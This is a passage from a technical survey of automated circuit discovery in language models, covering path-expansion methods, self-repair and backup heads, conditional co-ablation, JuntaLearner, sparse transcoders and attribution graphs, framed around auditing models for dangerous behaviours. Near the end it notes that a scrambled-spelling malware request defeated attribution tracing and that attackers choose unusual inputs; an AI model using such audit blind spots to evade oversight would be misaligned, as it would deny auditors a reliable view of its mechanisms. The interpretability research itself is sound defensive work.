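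Suppose an MLP block, C, adds 4 × min(1, x) to the correct answer's lead, where x is its total input. Two heads, A and B, each send C 0.9 on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, x is 1.8, so C adds 4 points. With A removed, x falls to 0.9 and C still adds 3.6, so A's measured effect is 0.4, and B's is the same. With both removed, C adds nothing. Together the two heads account for all 4 points, but a search with a threshold of 0.5 drops both of them. The search also omits C, because IPE records only complete paths and has dropped every path through C.

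Other methods treat the same small network very differently:

| Method | A's score | B's score | Result with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPE | 0.4 | 0.4 | Drops A, B and C |
| ACDC, testing A first | 0.4 | 3.6 | Drops A, then keeps B |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | Drops A and B |
| EAP-IG, with many points | 2.0 | 2.0 | Keeps A and B |

ACDC detects B because it has already deleted A when it tests B. EAP gives both heads a score of zero because C's output is flat at x = 1.8. EAP-IG also uses gradients from the range where C still responds to its input, so it divides the 4 points equally between the heads. Lowering IPE's threshold to 0.3 would keep both heads here. But if each had sent 1 instead of 0.9, removing either one alone would have no effect, and no positive threshold would keep them.

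Pruning can also go wrong one step earlier, when two heads' effects through the same component nearly cancel. Brunello and colleagues assume that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path the search has measured. But if one head raises the correct answer's lead by 3 points through a component and another lowers it by 2.9, the component's own effect is only 0.1, so the search drops it before finding either head.

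On IOI, IPE recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The component recovery is less impressive than it looks, because a lower threshold includes more components of every kind. Missing over half the edges is a shortfall for a method meant to show how components connect, although Wang and colleagues' list of edges may itself be incomplete.

The MIB scores that Brunello and colleagues report depend heavily on the model. Each cell in the table gives CPR followed by CMD.

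| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Patching every edge | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 | 0.85, 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.82, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.05 |
| IPE, removing paths | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.47, 0.53 |
| IPE, patching paths | 2.24, 0.02 | 0.35, 0.57 | 0.45, 0.54 |

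On GPT-2 small, the version of IPE that patches in values from another prompt is among the best methods. (Its CPR and CMD scores must come from different selections of edges, since circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.24 can't also be within 0.02 of the full model.) On Qwen, neither version does much better than a random ranking.

Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges for a model the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Although Qwen is only about four times the size of GPT-2 small, it has many more layers and therefore far more possible paths. The search kept evaluating the same edges as parts of different paths and found few new ones. A lower threshold might fix this, but the researchers found that the number of paths to evaluate grows exponentially as the threshold falls. They consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

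### Reading paths from a single run

UNPACK, from *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), finds paths by running the model once and working backwards from the chosen answer, without changing the model's activations. It divides credit for the answer among the components that contributed to it, then passes that credit back to whatever fed those components, until it reaches the input tokens.

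To divide the credit, UNPACK fixes every attention weight and neuron activation at its value from the run. It divides an attention head's credit among the tokens the head attended to, and an MLP block's credit among its neurons. Each share then goes back to the earlier components in proportion to what they supplied. Within a head, the query, key and value each receive a third of the credit. This equal split is a design choice, but the results were stable under the alternatives that Chen, Plaat and van Stein tried.

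In the example with A, B and C, UNPACK would credit A and B equally, since they sent C the same amount. On IOI, it typically ranked the S-Inhibition heads first among the inputs to the Name Movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys, which matches what Wang and colleagues had found by patching. UNPACK's scores for how strongly components interact also predicted the damage from cutting those interactions in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 within layers.

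However, credit is not the same as causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even those that didn't involve the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein could tell them apart from the IOI circuit only by running similar sentences in which no name repeats. On those sentences, credit fell sharply for the circuit's components but hardly changed for the first-layer ones. To make this check, an auditor has to know what to compare a prompt with.

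UNPACK can calculate each token's total credit exactly because it can sum over all paths without listing them. To identify individual paths, it has to list them, so it drops any with credit below 0.001 and keeps only the strongest of the rest. Chen, Plaat and van Stein acknowledge that this can miss weak paths in deeper models, much as IPE's threshold does.

*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to the mixing of paths in MLP blocks. It rewrites each layer of GPT-2 small as a sum of 29 terms, with separate terms for each head, for the MLP block, and for the route through each head and then the MLP block. Without corrections, the terms wouldn't normally add up to the layer's output, so two of the 29 are corrections. In the earlier example, where a block outputs 1 for the inputs 3 and −2 together but a total of 3 when it takes them separately, the correction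 would be −2. The sum is exact only because the corrections absorb every interaction between the paths, and the corrections don't belong to any of the paths the method then studies.

Chen, Yang and colleagues then ran ACDC on small batches of text and on two altered versions of each text. One version keeps the background but removes the pattern of interest, and the other keeps only the last token. A path counts as part of a skill if it often appears in the circuit for the original text but not in those for the altered versions. For induction, this left 466 paths. Removing them changed the model's predicted next word on almost every sample, while removing 500 random paths from the circuit had a much smaller effect. They also found that paths for complex skills were built on top of paths for simpler ones. But each batch of text needs three ACDC searches, and all of these results are from GPT-2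 small.

### The cost as models grow

The table compares the work for GPT-2 small and for a model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, which is typical of models with about 70 billion parameters. The larger model has about 39.7 million edges by the counting rules used earlier. F is a forward pass and B is a backward pass, both for one pair of prompts.

| Method | GPT-2 small | 80 layers, 64 heads | Largest model tested |
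|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 32,491 F | 39.7 million F | Llama family (at least 1 billion parameters) |
| EAP | 2 F, 1 B | 2 F, 1 B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| EAP-IG, five points | About 5 F, 5 B | About 5 F, 5 B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| AtP* | Under 4 F, 13 B | Under 4 F, 81 B | Pythia-12B |
| Edge Pruning | 1 F, 1 B per training step | The same | CodeLlama-13B |
| MAttr | 1 F, 1 B per training step | The same | Llama-3.1-8B |
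| IPE | Exponential as the threshold falls | The same, with far more paths | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| UNPACK | 1 F, plus 1,728 scores per token | 1 F, plus 409,600 scores per token | Pythia-6.9B |

A pass through the larger model also takes roughly 600 times as much computation. EAP's total computation therefore rises about 600-fold, and ACDC's more than 700,000-fold. The increase for the mask methods depends heavily on how many training steps they need. Arora and colleagues used 5,000 in their extended tests on Llama-3.1-8B, and a model with many more edges might need more.

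These requirements are for one behaviour. An auditor who wanted circuits for 10,000 behaviours would need 10,000 sets of prompts, with a suitable corrupted version of each prompt. With EAP-IG, the computation would be feasible even for a large model, so preparing the prompts and reading the circuits would probably be harder. Seth and colleagues call constructing well-formed pairs the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely confined to standard tasks.

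### A claim about a 70-billion-parameter model

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, January 2026) reports extracting circuits from Llama-70B, well beyond the sizes in the table. The method breaks MLP activations into features, groups related features into clusters, and uses a small neural network to decide which clusters to open up. For modular arithmetic, the paper reports a circuit of 347 features that kept 82% of the model's accuracy.

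They compare their method with an "exhaustive" search that must have covered only a small fraction of the possible circuits. They ran this search only on GPT-2 small and describe it only as brute-force enumeration, without saying what it enumerated. It took four hours, which at a billion candidates per second is enough time to try every subset of 43 parts. The circuit it returned had 47 parts, and the feature dictionary for GPT-2 small has 6,144 entries. Without knowing which candidates the search covered, a reader can't tell whether nearly matching its result shows that their method finds nearly the best circuit.

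The paper also gives a theorem that its method reduces the search from 2ⁿ steps to about n² log n. The theorem covers only the number of steps, not whether the method finds the smallest circuit or even a good one, so the hardness results for circuit search still apply.

There are other reasons for caution. The method leaves out attention heads, which Uddin and colleagues acknowledge makes the circuits incomplete. The features also leave 15–20% of the variation in the activations unexplained. One table gives the time for Llama-70B as 28,400 seconds (7.9 hours), but another gives 28.4 hours for a model of that size. The two tables agree for the smallest models. The reference list credits Edge Pruning to the wrong authors. The code is available only on request, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

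The circuits may still be correct, but even then the paper describes only part of the MLP computation behind a few tasks. Edge Pruning's search of CodeLlama-13B is still the largest well-documented search over all of a model's edges, including those involving attention.

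## What automated search misses

Circuit benchmarks mostly measure faithfulness. Completeness matters more to an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour or switch it off, because the model may have parts outside the circuit that can do the same job. Some of those parts start working only after someone removes the usual ones.

### Models that repair themselves

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three Name Mover heads in the IOI circuit, the eight Backup Name Movers took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these backups compensate. Removing the Name Movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the correct name's lead from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. An auditor who ablated only the Name Movers would therefore conclude that they hardly mattered. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together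 did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a much larger model and named it after the monster that grows new heads. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, through a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how far that score falls when a researcher ablates the layer and lets the rest of the model respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

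Two responses explained the difference. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

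Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The models compensated to some degree for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes ablating a head that had raised the correct token's score made the score even higher.

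Some of this repair happens without a backup head, so a search for backup heads would miss it. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies whatever the other components wrote.

Layers can also counteract each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven families of open-weight models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. When one layer's contribution was made stronger or weaker, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer therefore also removes some of the opposition to it, which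 can make the layer look less important than it was. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so auditors can learn little about how to handle it from the years of work on GPT-2's backup heads.

### Scores that depend on the other parts

Self-repair is one example of an interaction, in which the effect of one component depends on what the others are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that interactions affect ordinary patching scores. Researchers can patch in two directions. Noising puts a value from the corrupted prompt into the clean run and measures the damage. Denoising puts a value from the clean prompt into the corrupted run and measures how much of the answer returns. Most circuit searches use noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

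noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

In the earlier example, heads A and B each send 0.9 to an MLP block that adds 4 × min(1, x) points, where x is its total input. Removing A from the clean run loses only 0.4 points. Restoring A in the corrupted run, where neither head was sending anything, brings back 3.6 points. The interaction, −3.2, is negative because the two heads largely duplicate each other.

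Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of several models twice, once by noising and once by denoising. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by a single word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For IOI with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Neither method gives the correct ranking, because noising understates the importance of the backup heads, while denoising gives scores near zero to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads, which help only if other heads are working too.

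The same paper gives reason to doubt a common test of search methods, which uses transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component they patched. A method can therefore recover those circuits perfectly even if it can't handle backup components.

The combined effect of a group of components is the sum of their individual effects, plus an interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset. Because of these interactions, patching more components can have a smaller effect. In GPT-2 small, patching the 26 heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit lowered the correct name's lead over the incorrect one by more than patching all 144 heads did. Patching the other 118 heads as well as the circuit therefore restored some of the lead.

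Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. In *Slaying the Hydra*, the October 2026 paper that introduced JuntaLearner, scoring Llama's heads one at a time took 97 minutes on the slowest task. At that rate, testing every pair would take about five weeks and testing every triple about 32 years. The Name Movers and their backups form a group of 11 heads, and Llama has about 3 × 10²⁵ groups of that size.

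### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Patching in both directions finds some of these groups without listing them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the edges leading into a component by how they combine, using terms from logic circuits:

| Gate | When the receiving component works | Removing one edge (noising) | Restoring one edge (denoising) |
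|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Only if every edge is active | Destroys the effect | Restores nothing |
| OR | If at least one edge is active | Changes nothing | Restores the effect |
| ADDER | In proportion to the active edges | Removes one share | Restores one share |

Noising can find every edge of an AND or ADDER gate, but not every edge of an OR gate. ACDC keeps only one of an OR gate's edges, and which one depends on the order in which it tests them. EAP misses all of them.

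Chen and colleagues therefore run the search with both noising and denoising. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The extra computation doesn't grow with the number of possible groups.

They added this procedure to ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, and compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks in GPT-2 small. To measure completeness, they removed each circuit and tested how well the rest of the model did the task. The rest of the model did worse without the two-way circuits than without the others, so the two-way circuits had left out less of what the model could use.

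The two-way circuits also changed less from run to run. With Edge Pruning on IOI at 5,000 edges, a pair of noising-only circuits differed by about 510 more edges, on average, than a pair of two-way circuits. In the circuit that ACDC found for IOI, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different roles. This pattern is good evidence that the gate categories correspond to something real in the model.

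The method misclassifies some ADDER edges if one of the two searches keeps many more edges than the other. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the new circuits are no more faithful than the old ones, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

A completely dormant backup is a bigger problem for an auditor than an OR gate. The edges of an OR gate are already active on the clean prompt, but a dormant backup sends no signal there, so there is nothing to remove or restore.

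### Removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from a useless component by any score based only on the intact model's activations, gradients and single ablations. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), looks for the difference after an ablation:

1. The auditor supplies a set of primary heads, such as the three Name Movers.
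2. Ablate every other head in turn in the intact model, and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove the primary heads and repeat the measurements.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

The growth reflects every interaction between a head and the removed set, including those that involve several primary heads at once, yet the number of runs increases only in proportion to the number of heads.

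On the IOI circuit, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. About eight of the 133 other heads still ranked above a typical backup. Gong and colleagues also removed sets of three wrong heads that disturbed the model about as much as removing the Name Movers did. Backups then ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time, so the method wasn't just detecting heads that respond to any damage.

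They then tested whether the top eight heads carry out the repair. After removing the Name Movers, they froze those eight at their original outputs so that they couldn't compensate. This reduced the correct name's lead by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen. Adding the eight to a circuit without backups also made it respond more like the full model when the Name Movers were removed. The gap between the two responses shrank from 0.47 to 0.24, smaller than the 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' own circuit. Heads selected by a simpler ranking narrowed the gap further, to 0.18, but ablating them did much more damage on unrelated text.

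The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. On 11 of 12 other tests in GPT-2 small, the growth scores agreed with a direct measurement of repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, adding the heads that CoAx chose worked better than adding random ones. It also worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads, a more demanding comparison, in five of the eight.

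An auditor who has already located a behaviour could use CoAx to check for backups before trying to disable it. But the auditor has to supply the primary heads, so the method can't find a mechanism that nobody suspects.

### Learning which groups to test

JuntaLearner needs no list of primary heads. It tries to handle backups by corrupting heads in groups and by holding possible backups fixed.

*Slaying the Hydra* illustrates the second idea with the IOI circuit. By ordinary noising, the backups score 0.74 and the Name Movers only 0.14. If the researcher holds later components at their clean values, they can't compensate. The Name Movers then score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. (The backups score well above zero either way because they are already somewhat active in the normal run.)

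Since nobody knows in advance which heads are backups, the method can pick the ones to hold at random. The search works like this:

1. Give every head a score of zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and choose the k heads with the highest totals.
3. Corrupt all the chosen heads at once. Hold none, half or all of the later heads at their clean values, and measure how far the correct answer's lead falls.
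4. Use gradients to raise the scores of the heads whose selection makes the fall larger.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, the default sizes are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7.

A large group is likely to include both a head and its backup, so corrupting the group reveals an effect that neither would show alone. Smaller groups then help separate the important heads from those that happened to be chosen with them. The final ranking adds up the gradients from the whole search.

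The tests covered GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction, and tracking which object is in which box. Besides faithfulness, they measured two effects of corrupting the circuit while leaving the rest of the model free to respond. "Kill" is the damage to the task, as a share of the damage from corrupting every head. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to the other tasks. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task.

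| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact scoring, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Each of these numbers is an average over circuits of different sizes, not a percentage of the model explained. The average gives more weight to small circuits, and for kill and net it covers circuits of up to about 25 heads. If a ranking's circuits did no damage below five heads and all of it at five or more, its kill score would be about 0.5.

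The tuned results look better than they should, because the researchers picked the best settings using the same scores they report. With the default settings, which are a fairer test, JuntaLearner did about as well as exact scoring of single heads. Its clearest advantage over exact scoring is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact scoring, because the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the number of heads. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact scoring.

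Holding backups fixed mattered less than the IOI example suggests. Holding all eligible heads fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other two. The default settings for all three models leave the backups free. Starting with large groups improved every score on every model. According to the paper, the two techniques partly overlap because a group that includes a head's backup already prevents the backup from compensating.

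MAttr, which looks for parts that can do the task by themselves, nearly matched JuntaLearner on faithfulness but did much worse on kill and net. This matters for safety because the heads that can produce a behaviour may not be the ones an auditor has to remove to stop it.

The main tests searched only attention heads, so they would miss backups in the MLP blocks, which McGrath and colleagues found responsible for much of the repair in later layers. JuntaLearner also tests only a tiny fraction of the possible groups, so it isn't guaranteed to find every important one.

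### Different circuits for the same task

Redundancy also makes it hard to interpret two searches that return different circuits. The model may be using two mechanisms, or the searches may have kept different parts of the same one. Exhaustive searches had already found many valid circuits in tiny XOR networks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated these two possibilities in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

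The task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. If the prompt contains "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C" again, the model should output "D". Makou and colleagues made four sets of prompts from words in different frequency ranges, from rare to common, and a fifth set with words sampled in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

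Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on all the prompt sets and found no reliable evidence that it worked better on its own kind of word, although the circuits for rare and common words had different edges and those for rare words were larger. Edges found for only one frequency band helped on the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also produced different circuits that did the same job.

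A failure to find specialisation would mean little if the tests couldn't detect it. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and, after another, to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying. The tests could still have missed advantages smaller than one to three percentage points, and they didn't examine individual token positions or features.

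Auditors can therefore run a search several times, keep the edges that appear in most runs, and expect a fairly stable description of the mechanism. The circuits also passed a basic test of completeness. When Makou and colleagues ablated the circuits they had used to set ACDC's threshold, accuracy fell to zero, so the rest of the model could not do the copying alone. But even the circuit that made up the smallest share of its model, in Pythia-1.4B, had about 2,100 edges, and removing so many might also have damaged other abilities.

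The study also found a serious problem with the usual way of testing circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, even if the search selected only one. This raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Under the stricter test, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy in the models above 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%.

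### The same circuit for different tasks

Li and Subramani looked for the opposite problem, circuits that hardly differ between tasks. In five models, they collected circuits for 1,000 prompts from each of six tasks, taking the top 10% of components or neurons for each prompt. They defined a task's circuit as the components or neurons that appeared for at least half of its prompts.

With EAP-IG, these recurring parts made up 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit when circuits were built from components (attention heads and MLP blocks), and 3.9% when they were built from neurons. To test whether the circuits were specific to their tasks, Li and Subramani ablated each task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for components and 29.4 for neurons. With RelP, the other search method,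 the difference was 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons.

The component circuits weren't arbitrary, since for five of the six tasks, ablating the circuit did clearly more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. But the circuits seem to contain parts that the model needs for almost everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

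Addition was a partial exception. For each of the other tasks, Li and Subramani ablated only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in that task's circuit. This removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, but also 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. An auditor could probably disable addition this way, but the model would become noticeably worse at other tasks.

The neuron results are better for auditors than they look from the 3.9% figure. Although few neurons recurred, for most tasks ablating those few seriously damaged performance on that task and did much less harm to other tasks. The exception was IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The neurons that vary from prompt to prompt may do similar work to one another, like the varying edges in the Pythia circuits, or they may handle details of particular prompts.

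The choice of search method had a surprisingly large effect on which components were found. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of their combined parts, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Makou and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the two methods found different mechanisms, but an auditor who only listed the important components would get a very different list from each.

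Li and Subramani also tried using sparse autoencoder features as the units in Gemma-2-2B. The feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

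## Sparse features and sparse weights

Small units, such as neurons, give more task-specific circuits but make the search much larger. Sparsity is supposed to solve this problem. If only a few units are active on a given prompt, an auditor can ignore the rest, and if each unit connects to only a few others, the auditor can follow the connections by hand.

Sparse features can greatly reduce the number of pairs an auditor has to check. Anthropic researchers have described the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, with a dictionary of 30 million features, which form about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. On average, only 235 features are active at any one token. A ten-token prompt therefore has about 2,350 active features, counted separately at each token, and these form about 2.8 million pairs, which a computer can check. The check's usefulness depends on how well the features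 describe the model and how many prompts the auditor examines.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites one of the model's activation vectors, x, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It first calculates how active each feature is, using a function f that sets weak activations to zero, and then adds up the active features' directions to get a reconstruction x̂:

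a = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Training adjusts the matrix W, the directions, and the constants b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁‖d₁‖ + a₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k most active features.

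A sparse autoencoder shows what information a layer holds, but not how the model computed it. A feature before an MLP block influences a feature after it through the block's neurons, and that influence depends on all the neurons' other inputs.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the block. It reads the block's input and learns to predict the block's output, again using only a few active features. Each feature reads one direction, e, from the residual stream and writes another, d. Leaving attention aside, the direct effect of feature s on the input of a later feature t is

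aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

Suppose s has an activation of 3 and writes along the direction (2, 0, 1), and t reads along (1, 3, 0). The dot product of the two directions is 2, so s adds 6 to t's input, regardless of the other features' activations. The dot product is the same on every prompt, and an analyst can calculate it from the transcoder's weights alone.

Researchers usually can't check whether a dictionary contains the right features because they don't know what those features are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose features are known. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons but allows only eight to be active at a time, so the neurons themselves are the correct features. They gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then compared the directions each learned with those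 the neurons write. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best matches averaged 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder.

The transcoder clearly did better, and its reconstruction error was only about 1%. But a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a dictionary can reproduce a block's output almost perfectly with features that differ a lot from the units the model uses.

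### Building an attribution graph

In an early attempt to build circuits from features, Marks and colleagues inserted sparse autoencoder features into a model's computation and estimated how intervening on each one would change the output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that explaining the model's behaviour this way took thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Marks and colleagues interpreted smaller circuits by hand, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a faithfulness of only 0.21 for these circuits, where 1 would match the full model.

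Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that explains one answer to one prompt. The result is an attribution graph:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one.
2. Substitute the features for all the model's MLP blocks, leaving the attention heads alone. This is the replacement model.
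3. Run the original model on the chosen prompt. Save its attention patterns and the scaling factors from layer normalisation, and hold both fixed from now on.
4. At each layer and token, add an error node containing the difference between the real MLP output and the features' reconstruction.
5. Calculate the direct effect of every token, active feature and error node on each later feature and on the output. With the attention patterns fixed, these effects add up exactly.
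6. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model from step 2 on an 18-layer research model, using a dictionary of ten million features. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They left out prompts the original got wrong and the easiest ones, where it was more than 80% confident. After step 4 the agreement is perfect because the error nodes supply whatever the features missed, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

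For the pruning, the method has to measure each node's influence on the answer through every route in the graph. It takes the absolute size of each effect, scales the inputs of every node so that they add up to 1, and puts the results in a matrix A. The entries of A² cover the routes with two steps, those of A³ the routes with three, and so on. Their total is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. As with backpropagation, the computer includes every path without listing any of them.

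The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Stricter pruning makes a graph easier to read but explains less. The table shows this tradeoff for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, weighted toward the more influential nodes.

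| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness gives partial credit to nodes that are only partly explained, which can be misleading for long chains. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.80, but if the answer is three steps away from the prompt, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence on it traces back to the prompt's tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call this fraction the replacement score. For one prompt about telephone interviews, the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 before pruning. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Separate transcoders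 tend to produce longer paths, with more steps at which errors can enter. On another prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. When Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

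### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases and say that even in these they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures come from freezing the attention patterns, which has the same drawback here as in path expansion. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", the graph connects Claude 3.5 Haiku's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to whatever made the model attend to it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct, but leaves out how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases.

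Explaining an attention pattern means looking at pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. With 235 active features at each token, a single head could have up to about 55,000 such pairs for one pair of tokens. Gao and colleagues report that follow-up work by Kamath and others made progress on this but rarely produced simple circuits, because the computation is spread across several heads.

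Error nodes cause other failures. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in scrambled spelling to write malware, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, because the dictionary was trained on more ordinary text. It is a weakness for safety audits, since attackers choose unusual inputs on purpose.

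The graphs also show only active features, and sometimes the model's answer depends on a feature being off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model made up facts about someone, an auditor would need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if the auditor already has an idea of what to compare.

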